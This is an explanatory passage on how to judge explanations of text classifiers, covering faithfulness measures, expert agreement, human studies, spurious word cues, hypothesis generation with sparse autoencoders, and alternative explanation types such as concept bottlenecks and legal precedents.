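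On real texts, the measures can rank attribution methods in opposite orders. DeYoung and colleagues applied three such methods to one classifier of film reviews and averaged the faithfulness measures over rationales ranging from 1 to 50 per cent of the tokens.

| Source of the scores | Agreement with people's marks (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
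| Gradients | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Random | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

LIME did best on both faithfulness measures, but its scores agreed with people's marks hardly better than random scores did. Attention agreed with those marks best. A developer would therefore pick LIME, even though attention would please readers more.

### Broken sentences and unfamiliar texts

A fall in probability after words are removed can be hard to interpret, because the altered texts differ from those the classifier trained on. Zheng and colleagues warned of the same problem with masked words. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) therefore adds softer versions of both measures, which mask only part of each token's embedding. How much is masked depends on the token's score.

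*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found that a scoring method can also look better when the test alters text in the same way the method does. The paper compared two ways of scoring a word in sentences from film reviews. One deletes the word, and the other replaces it with words that BERT predicts for that position and averages the results. The researchers tested each method by deleting or replacing its top-scoring words one at a time and tracking the classifier's confidence, where a lower figure means a better method. Deletion did better when the test deleted words (0.424 against 0.473), while replacement did better when the test replaced them with BERT's suggestions (0.492 against 0.507). Pham and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency share this bias.

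More natural replacements are not always better, either. In a review that called a film a good "stepping stone" for its director, BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 0.98, so it mostly put the same word back and the word's score was close to zero. The score stayed close to zero even when the researchers replaced the weights in the classifier's final layer with random numbers. Medical notes contain many such predictable phrases.

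One alternative is to delete the top-scoring words from all the texts, train a new classifier on what remains and measure how much accuracy it loses. The new classifier has at least been trained on sentences with missing words. Removing a tenth of the words reduced accuracy from 92.7 per cent to 74.6 per cent for words chosen by deletion and 76.2 per cent for words chosen by replacement. When more words were removed, the differences between the methods could have been due to chance. Retraining takes a lot of computation, though, and it tests how informative the words are to a new classifier, while the expert wants to know about the one in use.

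Scores also shift when the texts come from a new source. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, expected highlights to become less faithful on unfamiliar texts, but in many cases the measures improved. These are the comprehensiveness scores for a classifier trained on business reviews from Yelp, using DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's activity on the text with its activity on a blank input:

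| Test texts | DeepLIFT | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Full film reviews | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

DeepLIFT's score rises on film reviews, but the score for random words rises by the same amount, probably only because the classifier had become easier to disturb. Chrysostomou and Aletras call such increases misleading and recommend trusting a method on new texts only if it beats random scores. Several methods failed this test. For a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on groceries, random words scored 0.27 and attention scored 0.22. A hospital that buys a classifier trained elsewhere is also using it on new texts, so it should not take a high score as a sign that the highlights suit its own notes.

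The researchers normalised the figures in this table by dividing each drop in probability by the drop for a blank input, which makes it easier to compare texts on which the classifier's confidence differs. In the pneumonia example, a blank input has a logit of −0.5 and a probability of 0.378, so the drop is 0.408. "Ward" accounts for 18 per cent of that drop and "consolidation" for 12 per cent.

### What sufficiency misses

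Researchers also use sufficiency to measure how informative human-marked passages are to a model. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested this use on six datasets and four transformers. If low sufficiency means that a rationale contains many clear cues, a model should easily learn which tokens belong to the rationale. The team trained models to identify those tokens and found that the models' success appeared to be unrelated to sufficiency.

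A low sufficiency score also did not predict that the classifier would label a text correctly. For most of the models, the tenth of texts with the highest scores had more correct predictions than the tenth with the lowest. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency mainly reflects how the rest of the text affects the prediction, and suggest calling it "contextual impact". In one of their examples, the words "the greatest family-oriented" get a higher probability of positive sentiment alone than in their full sentence, because the other words lower that probability. The comparison across datasets has only six data points, so it could easily miss a weak relationship. The results also varied between models, and ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT, showed little difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring texts.

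A low sufficiency score therefore needs further checking. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which compares explanations across languages, interprets sufficiency together with comprehensiveness. If a passage supports the prediction on its own but removing it barely changes the prediction, the passage may be more a summary of the text than the part the prediction depended on. Repetition can produce the same pattern, as with the email that stated an incriminating fact twice.

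### When experts mark different words

All comparisons with marked evidence assume that another expert would have marked roughly the same words. The usual check is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two people for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two clinicians each mark 20 words in a note of 100, and 10 of the words are the same. They agree on those 10 and on the 70 that neither marked, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Chance alone would give 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement and is much lower, at (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

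DeYoung and colleagues report average kappas between 0.62 and 0.85 for six of their datasets. For some of these, they compared each annotator with the majority of a group of two or three that included that annotator, which inflates the kappas. Doctors marked the evidence in the seventh dataset, which covers medical trials. The team expected the doctors to agree closely because of their expertise, but did not have two doctors mark the same article.

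Experts don't always agree on which text supports a prediction. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023), two specialists in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the human rights convention that the applicant accused the state of violating, they predicted the outcome and marked the text that supported their prediction. Across the resulting 76 pairs of case and article, the average kappa between their markings was only 0.24, and for three pairs it was below zero, which is worse than chance. One specialist marked an average of 485 words per pair and the other 373.

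Much of the disagreement came from the question the specialists were given. The court's database often lists only the main allegation, and average kappa was 0.09 on articles missing from that list and 0.28 on the others. The specialists also had trouble with Article 6, on fair trials, because it has many parts and nobody had told them which one was at issue. Longer accounts of the facts also reduced agreement. The specialists said they might pick the same facts but interpret them differently, and so predict different outcomes. Matching marks therefore don't prove that two experts have the same reason, since a mark leaves out the warrant.

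Xu and colleagues then compared the specialists' marks with highlights that integrated gradients produced for six classifiers. Agreement was poor, with kappas of about 0.09 to 0.12, but the fair comparison is with the 0.24 that a second specialist achieved rather than with perfect agreement, which would be 1. The three classifiers that also received the text of the legal article predicted outcomes better than the other three, but their highlights agreed no more closely with the specialists' marks.

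Agreement depends on the task too. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) measures it on three datasets with Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.84 for sentiment in film reviews, 0.64 for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 0.46 for hate speech. This order makes sense, because "terrible" is an obvious sign of a bad review, while the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical is harder to identify. But the figures are not strictly comparable, because in the film review and grammar tasks two people checked words that a language model had already chosen, which may have brought their answers closer together.

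The third figure may measure agreement about the labels for whole posts rather than about words. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) reports it when describing how people labelled posts, before describing how they marked words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists separate figures for the same dataset, 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for words. It also covers a set of Portuguese comments that two experts annotated, where agreement was higher for labels (0.75) than for words (0.62). People can evidently agree on a label without agreeing on the reason for it.

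When several people mark the same text, researchers usually keep the words that a majority chose. Muscato and colleagues prefer to record how many people chose each word. If all three clinicians mark "consolidation", two mark "fever" and one marks "cough", a majority vote gives "fever" the same weight as "consolidation" and discards "cough". Recording the counts preserves these differences, but it requires several experts to mark every document.

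Randomly chosen words can score well if people mark a lot of the text. If an expert marks 40 per cent of the words and a program picks the same share at random, precision, recall and F1 will all be about 0.4. In Mihaila's grammar test, random words had an F1 of 0.387, while twelve established attribution methods scored between 0.323 and 0.356. On hate speech, random words scored 0.293, compared with 0.290 for LIME and 0.276 for SHAP. Mihaila's own method scored higher than all of these, but it had learned from words marked as important in other tasks, so its higher scores are not evidence of faithfulness.

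### Asking people to guess

A more direct test is to see what people can do with highlights. Nguyen showed crowd workers a text with 10 or 20 highlighted words and asked them to guess which label a neural network had given it. Nguyen told them the network could be wrong. For film reviews, the workers guessed correctly 52 per cent of the time when the highlighted words were random and 87 per cent when they were chosen by deletion. For posts about Christianity and atheism, the best method raised the figure from 62 to 79 per cent.

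The network's mistakes are the most informative cases, because when the network is right, a worker can guess its answer by reading the review and ignoring the highlights. When the network had wrongly called a positive review negative, workers guessed its answer 36 per cent of the time if they saw ten random words and 78 per cent of the time if they saw ten words chosen by deletion.

Scores based on deleting words predicted the workers' success only moderately, with correlations of at most 0.37. For example, one email was clearly from the atheism group, but the network classified it as Christian with high confidence because of words such as "seminary", "thanks" and "proofs". Deleting a few of the highlighted words changed the prediction, so the highlight was faithful. Most workers still guessed atheism, because they couldn't know that these words were more common in the Christian group.

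Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni designed three tasks, each for a different use of an explanation. They tested seven attribution methods and two random baselines on product reviews and scientific abstracts. Correct answers earned 1 point if confident and 0.5 if hesitant, and wrong answers lost the same amounts.

| Task | What participants saw | Best average score (reviews, abstracts) | Random words (reviews, abstracts) |
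|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two classifiers | The text, with each classifier's highlights | 0.07, 0.12 | 0.02, −0.11 |
| Guess the predicted label | Only the top three words or phrases | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.06, 0.07 |
| Guess the true label when the classifier is unsure | Words for and against each label, with probabilities | 0.10, 0.17 | 0.05, 0.01 |

In the first task, one classifier was clearly worse, with an F1 about 0.09 lower than the other's. On product reviews, no method helped people spot the worse classifier significantly better than random highlights did. The raters also hardly agreed with one another. This task is the closest to what an expert does when deciding whether to trust a classifier, and it produced some of the weakest results.

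LIME had by far the highest score in the second task but scored close to zero on the other two. Its score in the second task was about 0.64 whether the classifier was right or wrong. This counts as a success under the task's rules, since participants had to guess the classifier's label. A clinician could object that LIME highlighted convincing words for wrong labels. In the third task, every method had a negative average score on misclassified texts, so participants usually failed to correct the mistake.

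Presentation also affected people's judgements. When two explanations were about equally good, people preferred the one with more highlighted fragments, and some marked down fragments that ran from one sentence into the next. The participants who judged the abstracts were graduates and postgraduates in computer science, mathematics, physics and engineering, so they had some relevant knowledge, but telling a physics abstract from a mathematics one takes much less expertise than making a diagnosis.

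### A fair test with experts

Neither Nguyen nor Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked whether the highlighted words justified the label. A test of highlights for pneumonia could add that question and avoid most of the problems above:

1. Take notes from the hospital that will use the classifier, as well as from the one that supplied its training data. Include plenty of wrong predictions, since these show most clearly whether a highlight helps.
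2. Have at least three clinicians label each note before they see the classifier's answer. Then ask them to mark all the evidence for their own label and to write down the rule that connects it to the diagnosis. In HateXplain, the person who marked the words was not always the one who had chosen the label, so some people had to justify someone else's decision.
3. Calculate how well the clinicians agree with each other, and use that as the standard for the highlights. If agreement is very low, clarify the question before testing any software.
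4. Prepare several versions of each note. One has the classifier's highlight, one has random words, one has the most frequent words in the note, and one has the words that a clinician marked. Use the same colours and the same number of highlighted tokens in each, and colour whole words only.
5. Calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency for every version, once by deleting words and once by replacing them. Report the difference from random words as well as the raw score.
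6. Show the versions to clinicians who did not take part in the marking, without saying where the highlights came from. Each clinician should see only one version of a note. Ask which label the classifier gave, whether that label is right, and whether the highlighted words are good evidence for it.
7. Put the same questions to developers, using the same notes.

The studies above used random words as their baseline, but the most frequent words are a harder baseline to beat. In the four-word note, the most frequent word is "ward", so this baseline would produce the same highlight as adding up the classifier's scores for each word. If that happened across hundreds of notes, the highlights would give clinicians little more information than a word count.

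If clinicians judge the label correctly 60 per cent of the time with one version and 70 per cent with another, the test would need about 350 independent judgements of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would need more in practice because several judgements from one clinician, or about one note, are not fully independent.

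## When a highlighted word looks wrong to an expert, is the model mistaken?

An expert would be right to reject "ward", which has no real connection with the label, but some other odd words reflect a pattern that she has not noticed. In Amazon reviews, "problems" is a sign of praise, because satisfied customers write that they have had "no more problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" is a sign of complaint, because customers mention when a part did not fit but rarely praise one for fitting, which they expect it to do.

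Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, tested whether people can make sense of such words. They studied only words that also predict the label in new texts, for reasons the word alone does not make obvious, and excluded words that predict it only through quirks of the training data. "Ward" would meet this criterion too if the new notes came from the same two hospitals, so predicting well on new texts does not prove that a word is a good reason.

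### Finding the odd words

Qu and colleagues trained a classifier for each of five product categories, using 200,000 one-star and five-star reviews. The classifiers used bags of words without embeddings and ignored very common words. Standard lists of such words include "no" and "more", so the classifiers probably processed only "problems" in the phrase "no more problems". That would explain why the word looks so odd on its own in a list.

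To find odd words automatically, the researchers took the 200 words with the most positive weights and the 200 with the most negative weights in each category. They used BART, a language model that can estimate whether one statement follows from another, to predict how likely each word was to be positive in reviews from that category. A word was odd if BART's estimate contradicted the classifier or was near the midpoint between positive and negative. BART's estimates correlated strongly (0.91) with the intuitions of crowd workers on a separate set of 600 words. Software can therefore predict which highlighted words will puzzle ordinary readers, at least for sentiment.

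The main experiment used 200 odd words and 300 crowd workers. Each worker saw four of the words and decided whether each was a sign of a positive or a negative review, listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The researchers divided the workers into six groups of 50. One group had no help, and the others had one or two of these aids:

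- a pie chart of the share of positive and negative training reviews among those containing the word
- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word
- up to five typical phrases for each sentiment, with three sample reviews for each phrase.

### How the phrase mining works

To find positive phrases for "problems", the algorithm takes every positive training review that contains the word. In each review, it starts from "problems" and adds neighbouring words, up to five on either side. BART estimates how likely each phrase is to be positive, and the algorithm keeps the shortest phrase that scores above 0.8. For example, if BART scored "problems" at 0.05, "more problems" at 0.04 and "no more problems" at 0.93, the algorithm would keep "no more problems".

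The algorithm then picks the most frequent remaining phrase. It adds others one at a time, preferring phrases that are frequent but differ in meaning from those already picked. It repeats the process for negative reviews, where it finds "problems with" and "problems since". For "minutes", the positive phrases include "5 minutes to install" and the negative ones include "broke within minutes".

Because the algorithm keeps only phrases that already sound positive or negative, it could make a spurious cue look sensible. In the pneumonia notes, a similar algorithm might return "on the ward with pneumonia". A reader would accept that phrase as evidence because of "pneumonia", although the classifier had highlighted "ward". The number of texts behind each phrase partly guards against this, and Qu and colleagues showed it to the group that had both the phrases and the pie chart.

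### What the aids changed

Without help, workers got the word's direction right 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. They both got it right and accepted the word as strong evidence only 25 per cent of the time. These figures don't show how often highlights puzzle people, because the researchers deliberately chose puzzling words. The table shows where each aid produced a statistically significant improvement over no help.

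| Aid | Direction correct | Direction correct and word accepted | Valid uses listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No, but close | Yes |
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Example reviews and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pie chart helps with direction because it practically gives the answer. Workers who had only the chart found the system no more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than workers with no help did, and were no better at saying how reviewers use the word. Qu and colleagues warn that such a chart can lead people to accept a word without understanding why it matters. Combining the chart with reviews or phrases worked best overall, improving both workers' judgements and their opinions of the system. No aid made workers significantly more confident in their answers.

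Some workers found good explanations. One wrote that "lasted" implies the product has stopped working, and another that "people don't tend to be happy if something just works". But the study doesn't show that the aids help people reject spurious cues. The researchers included only words that significantly improved the classifier, so the correct answer was always that the system should use the word. An aid that only made people more willing to agree would have done well. A harder test would also include words like "ward".

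The workers were also not domain experts, although all had shopped online and written reviews, so they knew how customers use these words. Clinicians might do better with medical words because they know more, or worse because they have firmer expectations. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2023) describes a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment service, who used a model that predicted which jobseekers risked long-term unemployment. It argues that explanations can draw people's attention to a feature that conflicts with their beliefs and away from other relevant features. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants sometimes used their intuition about features to find evidence against an AI's prediction. With a word like "fit", that could lead someone to overrule a correct prediction.

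### When surprise is the aim

A doctor using a classifier wants familiar reasons, but a researcher looking for new ideas may want unfamiliar ones. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), experts reviewed machine-generated hypotheses about persuasion. They rated 88 per cent of the hypotheses moderately or strongly novel, and 76 per cent of their reviews recommended pursuing the hypothesis. One reviewer who did not recommend pursuing a hypothesis called it "quite intuitive and trivial".

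*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method that turns patterns in text into statements that researchers can test. A sparse autoencoder breaks an embedding of each whole text into features. A regression selects the 20 features that best predict an outcome, such as whether a speaker in the US Congress is a Republican. For each feature, a language model compares ten texts that activate the feature strongly with ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. The method generates three descriptions and keeps the one that best identifies the strongly activating texts in a further sample of 200.

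HypotheSAEs replaces a highlighted word with a description that makes a claim. An earlier study found that the phrase "oil companies" was associated with Democrats, but this does not show whether Democrats were praising or attacking the companies. The corresponding description from HypotheSAEs is "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

A description can be clear without matching its feature exactly, so Movva and colleagues worked out how much predictive power it can lose. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, where the outcome lies between 0 and 1. Then

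S(description) ≥ S(feature) − (1 − m) / q

Here m is the lower of the description's precision and recall in identifying texts that activate the feature, and q is the share of texts that don't fit the description or the share that don't activate the feature, whichever is lower. Suppose the feature and the description each apply to 10 per cent of speeches, 85 per cent of the speeches that activate the feature also fit the description, and the feature's S is 0.30. The loss is at most 0.15 / 0.9, or 0.17, so the description's S must be at least 0.13.

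Searching thousands of features will also turn up some that predict the outcome by chance. The congressional model had 4,096 features, and testing each at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about 205 false positives even if no feature had a real association with the outcome. Movva and colleagues therefore tested the 20 final descriptions on new texts and used a stricter threshold of 0.25 per cent. Across three datasets, 45 of 60 descriptions passed, compared with 24 for the best rival method. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) similarly combines generating hypotheses on a large scale with testing them formally, for use in economics.

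Three computational social scientists who were not authors of the paper then rated the descriptions that had passed in the congressional speech and news headline datasets. By majority vote, 24 of the 30 were helpful, 29 were clear enough to apply to new texts, and 23 were both. The next-best method produced seven that were both. The raters judged whether a description helped them understand what predicts the outcome and whether they would want to explore it further. Their ratings are good evidence that the descriptions are worth investigating, but not that the descriptions reveal causes.

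Some of the descriptions that passed probably don't hold outside the period the data covers. The strongest sign of a Republican speech was the procedural phrase "I ask unanimous consent". The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both chambers and so did more of the scheduling of business. The association might well have weakened or reversed when Democrats took control in 2007.

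The headline data support stronger conclusions because the website Upworthy showed visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same article. Differences in clicks therefore can't be due to different kinds of readers choosing different headlines. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and headlines that asked the reader a question got fewer. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of one feature.

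Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. Similarly, an unfamiliar highlighted word can be worth researching long before it justifies a decision.

### Comparing like with like

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026), a follow-up to HypotheSAEs, deals with the confounders that produce cues like "ward". Its example is language about national parks, which predicts a politician's party because public land is unevenly distributed among the states, though the topic itself need not be partisan.

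Their main method asks the researcher to name a grouping, such as the state or the hospital, and subtracts each group's average:

adjusted feature = feature − average feature in the group

adjusted outcome = outcome − average outcome in the group

The regression then identifies features that predict the outcome within groups. It also gives more weight to texts from small groups. In the invented data from two hospitals, "ward" makes no difference to the label within either hospital, so after the subtraction it no longer predicts anything.

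Subtraction fails when a feature has opposite effects in different groups. Qu and colleagues found that "minutes" was a positive sign for car products, where it usually described quick installation, and a negative one for pet products, where it described how soon something broke. In pooled data, the two effects could cancel out. Xu, Liu and Ai handle such cases by adding a separate term for each combination of feature and group, so the feature's weight can differ between groups.

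They tested both methods on summaries of congressional bills with planted differences, and scored from 0 to 1 how closely the generated descriptions matched the planted differences. When the relevant group was rare, subtraction with extra weight for small groups scored 0.73, compared with 0.39 for the original method. When the differences reversed between two periods, the separate terms scored 0.60, compared with 0.48 for the original method.

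They also tried the first method on congressional speeches and on transcripts of mathematics lessons, with two expert raters for each. In the lessons, the outcome was how well teachers dealt with pupils' mistakes. The original method's suggestions included the use of "management language to enforce compliance". The new method, which adjusted for how much of the lesson was spent managing behaviour, suggested prompting pupils to explain concepts to one another. Raters gave the new method's distinctive suggestions an average of 3.10 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.50 for the original method's, but each average covers only about five suggestions. Like any check for a confounder, the method works only if somebody has recorded the grouping.

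### Four checks for an odd word

Four checks together usually give a good indication of whether a word is a spurious cue or a real regularity, though no single check is enough. The table shows the expected results for "ward" in the pneumonia notes and "fit" in reviews of car products.

| Check | "Ward" | "Fit" |
|---|---|---|
| Read the word in context, under both labels | Routine wording, whatever the diagnosis | Mostly complaints that a part did not fit |
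| Edit the word and run the classifier again | The score falls, though the patient's condition is the same | The score changes, and so may the meaning of the review |
| Test on data from another source | The link disappears at a third hospital | The link holds for car parts from another shop |
| Look for a mechanism that would make the link last | None, only one hospital's habits of writing | Customers take a good fit for granted |

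*Reading the contexts* in which the word appears is the quickest check and the one where an expert helps most. The expert should see texts with both labels and know how common each use of the word is, because a few well-chosen phrases can make almost any word look reasonable.

Editing the word shows what the classifier depends on. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) replace suspicious words with synonyms in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*. A synonym barely changes the meaning, so it should not change the prediction. In a complaint about a container that let bread go stale, changing one "bread" to "loaf" turned the prediction from negative to positive.

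This test can fail for a classifier that averages word embeddings. In the pneumonia example, "ward" and "bedside" have similar logits, so swapping them would hardly change the prediction, and "ward" would wrongly pass as genuine. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) attributes the excessive weight of spurious words to embeddings that wrongly place them near genuine ones. A better test for such classifiers is to delete the word or replace it with one that has a different embedding but no more medical significance, such as "clinic".

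*Testing on another source* is the best way to find links between words and labels that are quirks of one source, but a genuine link can also be limited to one source. Wang and colleagues compare each word's importance in two datasets and suspect words that matter in only one. "Spielberg" may help to classify film reviews but not restaurant reviews. "Delicious" may help only with restaurant reviews, yet it is a good reason to call one positive. The expert should therefore say in advance where the link ought to hold. A link between "fit" and complaints should extend to other car parts, but not necessarily to pet food.

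Wang and colleagues combined the comparison of datasets with the synonym test and asked crowd workers to check the results. Of the top 50 words for reviews of restaurants and other businesses, the workers confirmed 18 per cent as spurious at first, 30 per cent after the comparison and 56 per cent after the synonym test. For sentences from film reviews, the figures were 2, 4 and 32 per cent. The workers judged whether each word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. "Problems" would probably fail that test as a sign of praise, so the figures may count some real regularities as spurious. Wang and Culotta (2020) face a similar difficulty in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, because the second classifier they trained to separate spurious words from genuine ones learned from words that people had sorted by hand.

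People readily invent reasons, as the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study did, so a proposed mechanism should predict something that nobody has checked yet. For example, if Republicans asked for unanimous consent more often because they ran the schedule, Democrats should ask more often when they run it. Expert approval alone is not enough. One biologist confirmed that SMER's top terms were relevant to the field, but not that they attracted citations.

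### Real regularities that are still bad reasons

A word can pass all four checks and still be a poor reason in a particular case. "Problems" is a sign of praise on average, but a bag-of-words classifier gives it the same positive weight in "problems since the day I installed it". The classifier is wrong to count the word in favour of that review, as a reader can see from the rest of the sentence. Brand names raise a similar difficulty. "Pyrex" was among the important words in Wang and colleagues' kitchen reviews, and people may well like Pyrex dishes, but the brand name doesn't make a complaint about a cracked dish more positive.

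Other regularities are unacceptable even when nothing in the text contradicts them. Wang and colleagues also studied a classifier that used biographies to predict whether a person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons are men, and the dataset's creators had exaggerated this imbalance to encourage the classifier to use gender. Six of the ten words that the method flagged were gendered, such as "she", "his" and "mrs." These words did predict the occupation, but a person's gender is not evidence of the work they do.

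Removing such words can make a classifier less accurate. When Wang and colleagues hid the flagged words during training, overall accuracy fell from 97.5 to 92.7 per cent. The gap in accuracy between men and women shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 0.9, but mainly because the classifier became less accurate for women. Measurements like these can show how excluding a word affects accuracy, but people who know what the label will be used for should decide whether to exclude it.

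The purpose of the label matters most when decisions based on it could break the pattern the model learned. Qu and colleagues mention a model trained on patient records, which learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The usual explanation is that doctors knew these patients were in danger and gave them more intensive care. A hospital could reasonably use the pattern to forecast deaths under its current practice. But if it used the pattern to decide who could safely go home, patients with asthma would lose the care that had kept their death rate low.

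## Which explanations can an expert judge, and do they improve decisions?

A doctor can dispute the claim that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia by asking what treatment those patients received, but a highlight on "asthma" gives her no such claim to check. Other kinds of explanation give an expert more to check, and the table has an invented example of each for the label "pneumonia".

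| Explanation | Example | What a clinician can check |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest set of words | Without "consolidation" and "ward", the label would change. | Whether those words are enough for the diagnosis |
| Sentence | "The X-ray shows consolidation in the lower lobe." | What the finding was, and whether the note rules it out |
| Named concepts | Lung finding: yes. Fever: no. Cough: yes. | Each answer, against the note |
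| Earlier cases | Three patients with the same findings | Whether those patients were similar in the ways that matter |
| Written reason | "Consolidation with a fever suggests pneumonia." | The medical reasoning |

### The smallest set of words that changes the label

In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost look for a minimal set of words whose deletion changes the label. Deleting only some of these words does not change it.

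For the classifier that averages embeddings, such a set is easy to find. The classifier predicts pneumonia if the word logits add up to more than zero. In "consolidation ward ward the", the two occurrences of "ward" contribute 3.4, "consolidation" 2.1 and "the" −0.3, a total of 5.2. Deleting "ward" leaves 1.8 and deleting "consolidation" leaves 3.1, so neither deletion changes the label. Deleting both words leaves −0.3, which changes it. Software can find a smallest set for this classifier by deleting words in order of their total logits. For a neural network, software may have to try combinations of words. A text with 100 distinct words has 161,700 sets of three, so the software has to search selectively.

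Martens and Provost studied a system that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages. For one page, deleting "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult" together changed the label from adult to non-adult. "Welcome" makes sense in this list because some adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. Developers can use such a list to correct errors, managers to judge how often the system might block harmless pages, and customer service staff to explain why the system blocked a particular page.

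Anyone can test this kind of explanation by deleting the words. Unlike a list of the top ten words, it also shows which words together produced the label. But "ward" is still in the set for the pneumonia note, and the clinician still has no reason to accept it. Martens and Provost exclude systems where people must understand every possible decision in advance. They say this applies to many credit-scoring systems and suggest that it may apply to medical systems too.

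A minimal word set is a type of counterfactual, the form of explanation that Dhar and colleagues prefer for doctors and patients. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several types of explanation in a study with 286 people and reported benefits from counterfactuals. It did not test text classifiers, so it supports minimal word sets only indirectly.

### Sentences and named concepts

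Software can score a whole sentence by deleting it, just as it scores a word. *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) does this for long texts. One network in the paper, which judged from a review whether a beer looked good, relied almost as much on a sentence about the taste as on the one about the appearance. Its prediction was right, but any reader can see from the two sentences that it used irrelevant information.

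A sentence also shows whether the writer reported a finding or ruled it out, but it shows less precisely which words the classifier used. If "She went to the ward with consolidation" gets a high score, the clinician will probably approve of it, although the score may have come from "ward".

Another option is to build the classifier in two stages. The first stage reads the text and answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the patient has a fever. The second stage receives only the answers and calculates the label from them. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck, because all the information has to pass through the named concepts. In this invented example, each answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

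logit = −2 + 2.5 × (lung finding) + 1 × (fever) + 0.3 × (cough)

Suppose a note reads "no consolidation, fever", and the first stage misses the "no". It outputs yes for both consolidation and fever, which gives a logit of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. A clinician who compares these answers with the note can change the consolidation answer to no. The logit then falls to −1 and the probability to 0.27.

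In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested concept bottlenecks on knee X-rays and bird photographs. The models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and correcting their mistakes about the concepts made the final predictions more accurate. But the design can't guarantee that a prediction rests on good reasons. The first stage might mark "lung finding" as present because of the word "ward". If it passes on fractions such as 0.6 or 0.9, these can carry information about other parts of the note. Experts also have to choose the concepts and usually label examples of them, and a symptom missing from their list has no proper way to affect the prediction.

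### Precedents and arguments in law

Lawyers often argue from earlier cases. In 2024, Josef Valvoda and Ryan Cotterell proposed explaining predictions of court outcomes by identifying the precedents a model relied on. A lawyer can read a precedent and argue that the new case differs from it in an important way. The models they studied predicted outcomes reasonably well but did not use precedents as judges do. Such an explanation may therefore give a lawyer good grounds to reject the model's reasoning even when the prediction is right.

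In 2023, Joe Collenette, Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon turned Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on fair trials, into a structure of connected legal questions. Their program uses the answers to specific questions to settle more general ones, until it concludes whether the state violated the article. A lawyer who disagrees can trace the conclusion back to a particular answer or rule. The structure supplies the warrant that a highlight leaves out and identifies the part of Article 6 at issue, which the two human rights specialists in Xu and colleagues' study had struggled to work out. But specialists have to write the rules and keep them up to date, and somebody has to establish the facts before the program can apply the rules.

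Automatically chosen passages seem less convincing to lawyers. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) studied cases from the same court. An expert reviewed passages chosen by two automatic methods and by a second expert, judging whether they supported an outcome and whether they were sufficient for it. As the title indicates, the experts disagreed with the automatic methods.

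### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can label a document and then write a paragraph to justify the label. It writes this paragraph like any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next token. Its training texts include textbooks, court judgments and case reports in which people give good reasons, so it can write a good reason for pneumonia whenever the label is pneumonia. This process doesn't check the paragraph against the calculation that produced the label. If the model writes its reasons first, they can influence the label, but they may leave out something that influenced it more.

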